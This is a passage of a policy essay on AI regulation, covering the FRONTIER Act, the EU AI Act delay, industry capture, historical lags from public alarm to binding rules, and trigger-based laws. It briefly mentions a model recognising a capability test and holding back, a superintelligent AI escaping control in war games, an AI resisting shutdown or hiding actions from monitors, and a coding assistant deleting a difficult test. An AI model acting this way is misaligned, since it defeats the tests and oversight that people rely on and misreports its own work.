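In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that combined federal AI rules with a three-year preemption of state laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). LawAI called it the best federal attempt so far but said it should not pass as written, because it overrode too much state law and gave federal officials too little authority.

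Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised version, the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that states could no longer add their own rules for developers on outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep their laws on child safety, how people and businesses use AI, and their own purchases. The restriction on states is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois.

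In return, the federal rules would be tougher than SB 53 in several ways. A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in recent AI spending would have to hire a licensed auditor with access to unredacted records. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend dangerous models, including those used only inside the company. Fines for most violations could reach $1 million a day, and state attorneys general could help enforce them.

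The consumer group Public Knowledge objected to the June draft but now supports the bill, according to Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Charlie Bullock, a co-author of *Radical Optionality*, called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction" in a press release collected by Capitol Releases. The bill looks more like a bargain than regulatory capture, because the companies would get a single set of rules and their critics would get audits and emergency powers that no state had managed to impose.

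The industry could still gain influence later. The auditors would ask whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and the company that built the model would have most of the evidence about its benefits. Commerce officials could raise the thresholds for which companies the law covers, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. The summary also gives no end date for the preemption, which in June was to last three years. If a future administration enforced the law weakly, the states might be unable to step in.

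On 19 November, while the bill was still in committee, three other members announced a separate proposal in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

### Europe's delay

The EU passed its AI Act in 2024, and companies then lobbied over when it would apply. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. In November the European Commission proposed delaying the rules on high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed in May 2026 to move the main deadline from August 2026 to December 2027.

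The companies got much of what they asked for, but other factors also helped them. The technical standards that explain how to comply were late, and many European leaders feared that their economies were falling behind. The Trump administration was also pressing Europe to loosen its technology rules.

The delay matters less to transition plans than it might seem, because it didn't postpone the duties that the act has imposed since August 2025 on developers of the most powerful general-purpose models. Mistral and the governments of France, Germany and Italy had earlier tried to replace those duties with voluntary codes, but failed. The industry had more success delaying rules that affected thousands of ordinary businesses than removing those aimed at a few frontier developers.

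### Is the industry the main obstacle?

The AI industry has sometimes supported restraint. Its leaders called for a slowdown in September, and companies have also held back some of their own work. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and would hold back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

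The companies give something up by taking these steps, but the steps are small compared with what the plans require. The AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company can also end its pause at any time.

A joint pause would do more, but it could be illegal. Competitors who agree to produce less usually break antitrust law, because customers end up paying more. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Sam Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

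Public statements alone are weak evidence of an agreement, so the suit may well fail, but it still gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to keep executives from discussing a pause with rivals. A broad antitrust waiver has its own risk: executives who meet to discuss safety could also agree on prices, or on standards that newcomers can't afford. Most antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators, which seems a sensible compromise.

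One better reason to blame the industry is that voluntary restraint can prevent binding rules. In a 2000 study of American factories, John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett found that toxic emissions fell faster in states with more members of environmental groups. They argued that companies were cleaning up partly to head off new laws. The public may still benefit from such restraint, because the factories did pollute less. But voluntary restraint works badly when a company can quietly abandon it, as any of the companies could with the September accord.

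The other reason is that regulation can protect the companies it restrains. OpenAI could easily afford a licence application that costs $20 million, but a start-up might not be able to. The FRONTIER Act reduces this danger by putting its heaviest duties on the richest companies. The danger is harder to avoid with a strict compute limit, because whoever already has the best model keeps an advantage when everyone has to stop scaling up.

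The AI industry is plausibly the main obstacle to a law on audits or incident reports, since the public favours rules and few other organized groups oppose them. It is probably not the main obstacle to a worldwide halt. Even without industry lobbying, American leaders would still distrust China, and few voters would choose a candidate because of superintelligence. The industry has helped to spread the idea of a race with China, but officials have plenty of reasons of their own to believe it.

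### What the plans do about capture

*Radical Optionality* offers the most direct answer to industry influence, which is for governments to hire their own experts and pay them well. Companies would then lose some of their control over information, and officials would have less reason to seek industry jobs. This doesn't address campaign money, but the plan also requires little of companies at first, so they have less reason to fight it.

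MIRI's treaty and ControlAI's ban on superintelligence protect against capture more crudely, by leaving officials less to decide. A company has much less room to dispute whether a training run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP than whether a model is safe. Companies could still lobby over the exceptions and any later change to the threshold. ControlAI would also let industry fees fund the agency it proposes, so Congress would have to set the fees itself to keep a handful of companies from threatening the agency's budget.

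*AI 2040: Plan A* is more exposed to lobbying. Its capability ceiling rises over time, and each increase could be worth billions of dollars to the companies it limits. They would lobby every year until 2040 for a higher ceiling, in Washington and probably in Beijing. Making companies publish their algorithms would help outsiders check their arguments.

Leopold Aschenbrenner worries much more about spies than lobbyists. The project he proposes would turn the leading companies into one group of contractors that the government couldn't easily replace. Its managers would advise officials on whether the project needed more money and whether it was safe to continue, and would have an interest in saying yes to both.

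### Lobbies in a crisis

A crisis can break an industry's hold on policy. In 2000 large accounting firms persuaded allies in Congress to help them weaken a rule against selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Then Enron and WorldCom collapsed in accounting scandals. In July 2002 Congress banned most of that consulting, with only three votes against across both chambers.

The industry can get rules reversed once people stop paying attention. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress made banks move some risky trading out of the subsidiaries whose deposits the government insures. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's suggestions appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to undo this requirement. Congress repealed most of it in December 2014, in a long spending bill that few voters would read.

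Companies can also benefit from haste while the alarm is at its height. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from a technology may expose the public to regulatory capture, because they turn for expertise to the companies that have it. Lawmakers partly avoided this with the accounting ban because regulators had drafted a strict version two years earlier. The AI accord of September 2026 wasn't based on any such draft, and it left the companies to police themselves.

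## How long it takes to get from alarm to law or treaty

Congress passed its accounting ban about eight months after Enron went bankrupt. After Hiroshima, governments took 23 years to agree on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. It's easy to find precedents for either a quick or a slow response to AI, and the same precedent can look quick or slow depending on the starting date.

The response to a danger has at least four important dates: when experts identify the risk, when the public becomes alarmed, when governments adopt a law or treaty, and when the rule takes effect, meaning that somebody has to obey it. Lag is the time from public alarm until the rule takes effect.

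How long it took to get a treaty protecting the ozone layer depends on which event counts as the alarm. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Governments began formal talks on limiting CFCs in December 1986 and adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987. It took effect in January 1989.

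Countries adopted the treaty nine months after the first formal talks, 28 months after the discovery of the ozone hole and 13 years after the original hypothesis. Nobody had to comply with it until more than 14 years after the hypothesis. The date of public alarm is debatable, because many Americans stopped buying CFC sprays in the 1970s and the United States banned most of them in 1978.

For most transition plans, the most useful measure is the lag between public alarm and a law or treaty taking effect. The plans generally expect governments to act once people are alarmed, and a treaty that hasn't taken effect can't stop a training run.

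### Ten cases

The first two dates in each row involve some judgement, especially for slow harms such as smoking.

| Danger and response | Experts identify it | Public alarm | Adopted | Takes effect | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide: US drug law | November 1961 | July 1962 | October 1962 | October 1962, for new drugs | 3 months |
| Chernobyl: convention on notifying other countries | By 1984 | April 1986 | September 1986 | October 1986 | 6 months |
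| Three Mile Island: US emergency-planning rules | 1975 | March 1979 | August 1980 | November 1980 | 19 months |
| AI: EU AI Act | By 2019 | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | June 2024 | February 2025, for the first bans | 26 months |
| Ozone loss: Montreal Protocol | 1974 | May 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 | 3 years 7 months |
| Financial crisis: Basel III bank rules | By 2005 | September 2008 | December 2010 | From January 2013 | 4 years 4 months |
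| *Titanic*: safety-at-sea convention | By 1911 | April 1912 | January 1914 | January 1933, in a revised version | Almost 21 years |
| Nuclear weapons: Non-Proliferation Treaty | June 1945 | August 1945 | July 1968 | March 1970 | 24 years 7 months |
| Tobacco: World Health Organization convention | 1950 | About 1953 | May 2003 | February 2005 | About 51 years |
| Leaded petrol: US limits | 1922 | October 1924 | December 1973 | Late 1970s | More than 50 years |

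The median lag is about four years. Six of the ten responses are agreements between countries, and of those, only the one after Chernobyl took effect within three years.

Rules can also start to take effect years before they apply in full. Basel III, which sets how much capital banks must hold against losses, started to take effect in 2013, but its main capital requirements weren't fully in place until 2019. The EU AI Act's delayed rules on high-risk uses will apply almost three years after its first bans took effect.

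### Why some responses were quick

When the Chernobyl accident happened, governments already had the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employed lawyers and nuclear engineers and had both superpowers as members. In 1984 and 1985, the agency had published voluntary guidelines on reporting accidents and helping other countries. Experts turned these into two draft treaties in only four weeks in the summer of 1986.

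The cause of the disaster was also clear. Workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation two days after the explosion, and the Soviet Union soon had to admit the accident. Fallout had crossed borders, so other countries wanted more than a change in Soviet law. The remedy placed little burden on governments, which had to warn their neighbours only if they had an accident. The notification treaty also needed just three countries to agree to be bound, and it took effect 30 days after the third did.

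Three Mile Island did little harm outside the United States and led to no treaty. American regulators could still act fairly quickly because they already had the power to write new rules for reactors.

The 1962 drug law was even quicker because Congress already had a bill. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating the drug industry since 1959, mainly over high prices, and his bill was in trouble when the *Washington Post* reported how Frances Kelsey had kept thalidomide off the market. Congress then passed it unanimously. The law's best-known requirement, that companies prove their drugs work, had little to do with thalidomide, whose problem was safety.

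The ozone treaty needed DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, to change its position. DuPont had resisted limits for years, but in 1986 it came out in favour of an international one. It knew of possible substitutes, but they would be more expensive, so customers had little reason to switch unless governments restricted CFCs. American companies had also lost much of their spray-can business to the 1978 ban and wanted foreign competitors to face limits too. The first treaty only required rich countries to cut their CFC use by half over about a decade, but governments later strengthened it into a full phase-out.

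Frontier developers have no comparable reason to want a halt, because they have no safer product that a halt would help them sell. They may be more willing to accept audits or security rules that their competitors would also have to follow.

Existing institutions helped after the financial crisis too. Central bankers had been writing international standards together in Basel since 1974. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that crises speed up the use of existing legal powers and forums but rarely create new ones.

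GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026) describes another quick response. In 1988 the Morris worm, a graduate student's self-copying program, disabled about a tenth of the early internet in under a day. Within weeks, the Pentagon's research agency set up the first computer emergency response team. Hardly anyone had a reason to resist it, since the team offered help and couldn't give orders.

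### Why others took decades

In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to a lead additive for petrol at a New Jersey refinery, and New York City banned the fuel. But in 1926 a government committee found no good grounds for a general ban, and the city later dropped its own. Lead did most of its harm slowly, to people who couldn't tell what had caused it, and the industry paid for much of the research over the next forty years. The federal government got clear power to regulate fuel only in 1970. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they needed to meet new pollution limits.

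Tobacco has a similar history. Lung cancer usually appears decades after people start smoking, companies denied the link, and governments earned money from cigarette taxes. The lag also depends on which law counts as the response. The United States required warnings on cigarette packets from 1966, about 13 years after the public alarm, while the international tobacco convention took about 51 years.

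The danger from nuclear weapons had an obvious cause, but the most powerful governments wanted the bomb. The GW Regulatory Studies Center writes that effective treaties came only after two decades of escalation and the near miss of the Cuban Missile Crisis. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible partly because the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and it let them keep their own weapons for the time being.

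The United States and the Soviet Union had managed one agreement much faster. In August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, they signed a treaty with Britain that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had been arguing about a test ban since 1958, largely over inspections, and reached agreement by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to detect from abroad. An agreement to limit compute would be difficult to speed up this way, because nobody can tell from outside a data centre exactly what its chips are doing.

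The safety convention after the *Titanic* was delayed for a different reason. Governments adopted it within 21 months of the sinking, but the First World War began before it could take effect. Countries had to negotiate a new version in 1929, which took effect in 1933. Shipping lines and national governments had meanwhile improved lifeboat provision themselves, so passengers got some of the benefits earlier.

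### The crises missing from the table

Most of these cases are famous because a law or treaty eventually followed, so the table makes governments look more responsive than they are. The 2011 Fukushima disaster received the same severity rating as Chernobyl, but the international response was a non-binding action plan. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors.

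Adding ten crises like these would leave half of the twenty cases with no date for a binding response, and would raise the median from four years to more than fifty, or to never. Nobody has a full list of alarms that produced no binding response, so the true median is unknown. The table is better evidence about what sped up or delayed successful responses than about how likely AI is to prompt one.

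The cases also don't prove that alarm produced each law. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out. ChatGPT led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models, but the EU would probably have passed some version of the act without it.

### Can the plans wait four years?

Suppose public alarm about AI began in September 2026, when the heads of leading companies called for a slowdown. This assumption favors the plans, since few people voted on the issue in November. If a rule took as long as the one after Three Mile Island, it would take effect in April 2028. If it took as long as the ozone treaty, it would take effect in April 2030, and if it took as long as Basel III, in January 2031. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 if governments don't step in. These lags would matter much less if AI changes the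 world over several decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

National measures have the best chance of arriving in time. Aguirre's example allows about a year between a requested pause and binding licensing. That is slower than the 1962 drug law and faster than the rules after Three Mile Island, but both relied on agencies that already existed. Aschenbrenner's government project could start with contracts and money, and it doesn't need a foreign government to agree. ControlAI wants national laws first and then a treaty, so the two delays could add up. If a national law took 19 months and the treaty then took as long as the ozone one, the treaty would arrive in November 2031.

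Scher and colleagues don't expect governments to adopt their draft treaty immediately, and they propose putting it into effect in stages. Their plan has no deadline, but with every year of delay, companies have more chips and better algorithms that a treaty would need to control.

### Plan A's deal in 2029

*AI 2040: Plan A* has a more definite schedule. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says a president would make the choice in 2028 or 2029 and other countries would join over a year or two. The table assumes that a new president takes office in January 2029 and opens talks with China in March. It shows when inspectors would be at work if the talks went as fast as those for four earlier nuclear agreements.

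| Agreement | Talks | From signing to taking effect | Further wait for inspections | Same pace from March 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START (US and Russia, 2010) | 12 months | 10 months | 2 months | March 2031 |
| Iran nuclear deal (2015) | 21 months | 6 months | None, because inspectors were already in Iran | June 2031 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty (US and Soviet Union, 1987) | 6 years | 6 months | 1 month | October 2035 |
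| START I (US and Soviet Union, 1991) | 9 years 1 month | 3 years 4 months | 3 months | November 2041 |

Even the fastest pace would be too slow for Plan A, because its companies would fully automate their own research in 2030 if nobody stopped them. New START was also easier to negotiate than an AI treaty would be, because it replaced START I, under which American and Russian inspectors had been visiting each other's bases for almost 15 years. At START I's pace, inspections would begin after Plan A had ended in superintelligence.

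Plan A partly avoids the problem of slow treaty negotiations by pausing AI training first. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, countries would declare their compute and stop new training, then negotiate at length over how to resume. Only the freeze would have to be agreed quickly.

The Iran nuclear talks are a good precedent. American and Iranian officials were meeting secretly in Oman by March 2013, and an interim freeze on parts of Iran's nuclear programme took effect ten months later, in January 2014. At that pace, Plan A's pause would start in January 2030, with hardly any time to spare. Counting only from October 2013, when formal negotiations with a new Iranian government began, the freeze took three months, and the same pace would give Plan A a pause by June 2029.

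Checking the pause could start with simple methods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing security cameras immediately if governments let them into the data centres. More advanced monitoring equipment would take one or two years, but without it inspectors would know much less about what the chips were doing. China and the United States would first have to agree on access. Neither has inspectors in the other's data centres, whereas the IAEA had inspectors at Iran's nuclear sites.

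Approval in the United States could take longer than the talks. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. A president can make a political agreement without that vote, as Barack Obama did with Iran, but the next president can abandon it just as easily. Skipping the Senate would save months in 2029 but make it easier for a new president to abandon Plan A in 2033.

Negotiators would also have to settle how to decide which kinds of AI training to ban when China and the United States disagree. One critic objects that Plan A has no procedure for this. Both countries would probably want one before letting a rival threaten their data centres. The AI Futures Project replied that it had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better proposal. That is reasonable for a scenario, but real diplomats would have to write the procedure, which could easily take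 longer than agreeing to count chips.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly sympathetic review, calls the time it took to reach a real nuclear deal "grounds for concern". It says the plan's later limits on robots would probably be the hardest part to negotiate. China would object to equal limits per person because they would reduce its lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on how many robots each country already has. The review sensibly suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two.

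The arrangement Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours is closer to the Allies' cooperation in the Second World War than to a conventional treaty, with hundreds of American and Chinese officials in constant contact. Alliances can form quickly. Britain and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to fight together three weeks after Germany invaded the Soviet Union in June 1941. But they had a common enemy that was already attacking them, and neither had to open its most secret weapons work to the other. The comparison therefore supports a quick pause better than quick inspections.

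### What AI and emergency powers could speed up

AI could save time on drafting because it can compare versions of a text, translate them, find contradictions and suggest compromises overnight. If it had reduced the four weeks of drafting after Chernobyl to a day, governments might have adopted the conventions in four months instead of five. AI could also help regulators sort through public comments on a proposed rule, though companies could use it to write many more comments.

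Drafting was a small part of the delay in the slower cases. The START I talks dragged on partly because the two sides disagreed about American plans for missile defence. Then the Soviet Union collapsed, and the treaty couldn't take effect until Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet missiles on its territory. AI advisers might help leaders see where their interests overlap, but each government would have to trust the advice, and the US Senate would still have to vote.

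Emergency powers can save much more time. The Commerce Department took Claude Mythos off the market in June 2026 without a new law, and a president might use similar orders to begin a pause while Congress debated. But courts could overturn these orders, and a president could withdraw them as soon as companies or voters complained.

Emergency diplomacy can get inspectors into a hostile country within weeks. On 21 August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and the United States threatened to bomb the Syrian government. By 14 September, American and Russian negotiators had agreed on a plan for Syria to give up its chemical weapons. Syria agreed to follow the Chemical Weapons Convention before it formally took effect there, and inspectors arrived on 1 October, 41 days after the attack.

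This was possible because an international agency already had trained inspectors and rules for them to follow. Syria was also much weaker than the countries pressing it to agree, whereas nobody could force China or the United States to accept inspections in the same way. Syria moved quickly but kept some of its chemical weapons hidden, and its forces used sarin again in April 2017.

An emergency can also come too late for a quick response to help. Kokotajlo says his team has run about 100 war games on AI. The players representing the United States and China have often agreed to shut down their data centres, but usually only after a superintelligent AI has escaped human control.

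## Building powers before the political will exists

After a wake-up event, governments spend much of the time before a law passes on work they could have done earlier, such as drafting rules and hiring people to enforce them. Several writers on AI want governments to start that work now, even though strict limits have little chance of passing soon.

The economist Milton Friedman gave the classic statement of this strategy in 1982. Economic Sociology & Political Economy's *Milton Friedman on the Import of Crises* (2023) quotes his view that only a crisis produces real change, and that "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". He thought people like him should keep alternatives available until "the politically impossible becomes politically inevitable".

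Friedman had seen this happen with his 1953 argument for letting markets set exchange rates, which he published when most rich countries fixed them. Governments adopted the idea only in the early 1970s, when the fixed-rate system broke down. They might have done so without him, since they had few alternatives left.

An essay can go unused for 20 years at no expense, but the AI proposals also call for staff, legal powers and equipment, which somebody has to pay for every year.

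### Three proposals

Winter and Bullock would start by getting the government more information. A rule the Biden administration proposed would have required developers of the most advanced AI to tell the government the results of their safety tests and how they protected their models from theft. Winter and Bullock estimate that about five companies would each have had to send one email every few months. They also want to protect employees who warn a federal agency about a serious danger, even if nobody has broken a law. California's SB 53 protects employees who report catastrophic risks, but only if managing those risks is part of their job.

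Winter and Bullock's next priority is for governments to hire more specialists than current work requires, and perhaps to keep a "reserve corps" of private-sector experts to call on in an emergency. They would also give agencies flexible legal authority, such as the power to update the definition of a frontier model. Restrictions on companies would come later, if the danger became clear. They accept that much of this effort may be wasted, and would fund a measure even if it had a 95% chance of achieving nothing.

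MIRI's off switch is more ambitious, because it would have to work worldwide, and for decades if necessary. Barnett and Scher suggest that the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of countries might control it. The switch would have several levels, so officials could stop some activities and leave others alone. In an emergency, containing an escaped AI would come before any wider pause.

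To use an off switch, governments would first have to decide who could give the order, who would carry it out and how many false alarms they could tolerate. Barnett and Scher list these as open research questions and say that off-switch plans still lack a concrete goal. They suggest designing a minimal version, which might work only inside the United States.

Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House propose a kit for use after a crisis:

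- **Draft treaties.** Governments would agree on the main duties and wording now, and adapt the details to the crisis. The model is a 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol that limits HFCs, a group of refrigerants that warm the climate. An American-led draft existed years before other governments were ready to agree.
- **Red lines.** These are agreed descriptions of unacceptable risks. Crossing one would start a set procedure, such as reporting a threat when someone uses AI to design a biological weapon.
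- **Trigger conditions.** A defined emergency would automatically give officials temporary powers to demand data and restrict AI systems, subject to the courts.
- **Mandates for safety institutes.** The government bodies that test AI would get a formal role in crises, and allied countries could form joint teams to work out what had gone wrong.
- **Back-channels.** Leaders and experts could talk privately, as Washington and Moscow have been able to do since they set up a hotline after the Cuban missile crisis.

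Wilkinson and colleagues call this approach "explicitly second-best", because they would prefer governments to agree before a crisis. Their draft treaties would leave the hardest questions about enforcement and sovereignty until governments were ready to approve the treaties. The United States and China disagree most about those questions, so a draft might save less time than it appears to.

### Rules that wait for a trigger

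A government adopts a trigger rule now, but the rule takes effect only when someone observes a specified capability or harm. AI companies already make voluntary promises of this kind, called if-then commitments. In an example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, if a model can meaningfully help novices make weapons such as bioweapons, its developer will tighten security, restrict the model's use and monitor it in real time.

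Governments could do the same by treaty. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that training above a compute threshold should trigger audits, and that a network of national safety institutes could then pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

Trigger rules can attract votes from people who disagree about AI. A legislator who thinks superintelligence is a fantasy can support a rule that would apply only if AI became extremely dangerous, because they expect it never to apply. Trigger rules also partly address Gwern's complaint that promising to act after a "warning shot" commits nobody to anything, because legislators have to specify in advance what evidence would trigger the rule.

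Suppose Congress passed this invented rule, with the Commerce Department's testing office, CAISI, in charge:

> If CAISI finds that a model can copy itself to outside computers and run there for 24 hours without human help, its developer must stop training any more capable model until CAISI confirms that the developer can contain it.

CAISI would certify the trigger, so it would need access to unreleased models and enough staff to test them. Almost every phrase in the rule would also give someone a way around it.

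| Wording | How to get around it | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| "can copy itself" | The developer trains the model to fail a known test, or the model recognizes the test and holds back | CAISI keeps its tests secret and changes them often |
| "for 24 hours without human help" | The model lasts 23 hours, or the developer says that a tester helped it | CAISI can act on a near miss if outside experts agree |
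| "CAISI finds" | Officials who don't want to know the answer never run the test | The law sets test dates and sends the results to Congress |
| "any more capable model" | The developer calls its next model an update | The ban covers all training above a compute limit |

Officials have avoided a legal trigger by refusing to say whether its conditions were met. In July 2013, Egypt's army removed President Mohamed Morsi. American law required the government to cut off most aid to a country after a military coup against an elected leader. The Obama administration concluded that no law required it to decide whether a coup had taken place, so the aid cutoff never took effect.

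Legislators can also cancel a trigger when it starts to hurt. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula that would cut payments to doctors under Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, if spending grew too fast. Congress allowed one cut in 2002, blocked later ones 17 times and repealed the formula in 2015. AI companies would probably lobby against a trigger at least as hard as doctors lobbied against these cuts.

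The test has to be convincing. Scholefield and colleagues cite researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. An AI might answer biology questions well and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing tests to provide it.

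The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, is triggered mainly by what an AI has already done. One trigger is unintended conduct by an AI that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage. Others include interfering with a lawful shutdown instruction and hiding an action from a monitoring system. The bill also covers an AI that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend. Read literally, that could include a coding assistant that deletes a difficult test instead of fixing the program.

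Under the bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security "may order" a response to an incident but doesn't have to. A company could ask the department to reconsider an order, and the request would fail if the department didn't answer within five days. The company could also go to a federal appeals court. The secretary's discretion would make it possible to avoid treating a deleted test as a national emergency, but it would also let the secretary ignore a serious incident or single out a company that the president disliked.

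Because the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, a test showing that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown wouldn't be enough for an emergency order. Yet sceptics in the study by Philip Tetlock and others expected that kind of evidence to change their minds more than a deadly accident would.

### Does preparation need as much will as action?

Even modest preparation has been difficult in the United States. Companies didn't object to the basic idea of the Biden administration's reporting requirement, but the government dropped the rule after Trump revoked the executive order behind it. Winter and Bullock note that Congress enacted only 27 bills in 2023. In June 2026 Trump ordered a new process for testing AI models, but Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026) reports that the government missed its own deadline for building a framework to prevent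 AI crises.

Building an off switch for AI takes much more political will than passing a reporting rule. A company that expects a halt to ruin its business will fight the inspections needed to make a halt possible. China would have to let foreign inspectors into its data centres before anyone could trust the switch, and that access is also one of the hardest concessions in a treaty to halt AI. Barnett and Scher acknowledge that getting decision makers to support building the switch is the most difficult hurdle.

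MIRI replies that countries could build an off switch without agreeing that they need a halt. This is a good argument for setting up an American chain of command or researching inspection equipment. It is a much weaker argument for inspections in China, because a government can want the ability to stop AI and still refuse to give a rival any say over its own data centres.

### Powers that officials could abuse

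One objection to building powers early is that a government might use them too soon or against its critics. Bullock (2026) admits that he can't promise it won't. He still expects capable regulators to benefit companies in the long run, because if the public suddenly demands regulation, companies will want officials who can write narrow rules.

He and Winter deliberately left wider emergency powers out of their proposal. They consider the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic an apparent abuse, but note that in a real emergency the president might need to take the same steps, such as cutting an AI company out of defence supply chains or forcing it to change a model. They suggest allowing governments to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders, which would preserve some of the protection that officials now provide by disobeying such orders.

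The June order against Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models is the best argument against doing nothing, because it shows that the government already has strong emergency powers and few rules for using them. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* complains that officials published no threshold or technical finding, and that there was no independent review or way to contest the scope of the problem. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the order raised questions about whether Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon played a part. Without a public explanation, outsiders can't tell whether it did.

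A law written in advance could give regulators milder remedies than a full shutdown. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) wants regulators to let a company repair its safeguards first. If that failed, they could restrict the dangerous function or limit who could use the model. When Mythos returned, the government limited access to roughly 100 vetted American institutions. The center takes this as proof that the government could have avoided a full shutdown. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes a review agency with AI-specific emergency powers and safeguards against capture.

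However, an independent agency may be hard to create. A commenter on Bullock's essay pointed out that on 29 June the Supreme Court ruled that the president can fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will. Congress could still require published reasons and quick court review, but it would have trouble protecting the officials who certify a trigger from a president who wanted a particular answer.

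### Delay and decay

Preparation can become an excuse for delay, because a company that opposes every binding rule can still support more research, more testing and better-paid officials for years. Winter and Bullock would begin stricter regulation once it was clearly needed, but they don't say what evidence would show that it was. Another commenter on Bullock's essay said that deciding when to use the option was the harder problem.

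Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules can keep campaigning for them in the meantime. This is persuasive as long as campaigning and preparation don't compete for legislators' time. A trigger or a fixed date for a vote would make it harder for preparation to go on indefinitely.

An off switch could also encourage leaders to take more risks because they believe they can stop later. Barnett and Scher warn that a government might use the switch too late, and that the spread of powerful open models could make it useless.

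If no crisis comes, politicians may stop paying for preparation. In 2006 California prepared for a flu pandemic by buying three mobile hospitals, 2,400 ventilators and about 50 million masks. In 2011 it cut the programme to save less than $6 million a year. When Covid arrived, the state had given away the hospitals and ventilators, and many of the remaining masks had expired.

AI preparations would go out of date faster than masks. Scholefield and colleagues report that some researchers want governments to revise compute thresholds every couple of months. Regular use would help, because an office that tests every new model has to keep its skills and equipment current. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend crisis exercises for the same reason. Winter and Bullock are less worried about decay, since they think most of their preparations would become unnecessary if AI progress stalled. But if progress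 continues, years of budget cuts could still weaken the preparations before a crisis arrives.

### Which plans gain the most

A government takeover of AI development gains the least from powers built in advance. The government could start one with contracts and money, although Winter and Bullock argue that even Aschenbrenner's project would go better with experienced staff and good information. A standing power to seize AI companies would be the most helpful legal preparation, but also the easiest to abuse.

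Licensing gains more from early preparation, because a regulator needs people who have tested many models before it can judge one under pressure. This preparation is probably the safest investment, since those people would be useful even if Congress never required a licence.

Compute limits gain the most from early preparation. New inspection equipment could take years to develop, and an emergency vote can't make up for that. Starting chip tracking early would help even more. If the world's stock of AI chips kept tripling every year, a registry that recorded every new chip from January 2027 would cover eight-ninths of all chips by January 2029. If governments waited until 2029, they would have to find those chips themselves. The United States could begin with American-designed chips, which are most of the world's supply, but it would need Beijing's help to count the ones China designs and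 makes for itself.
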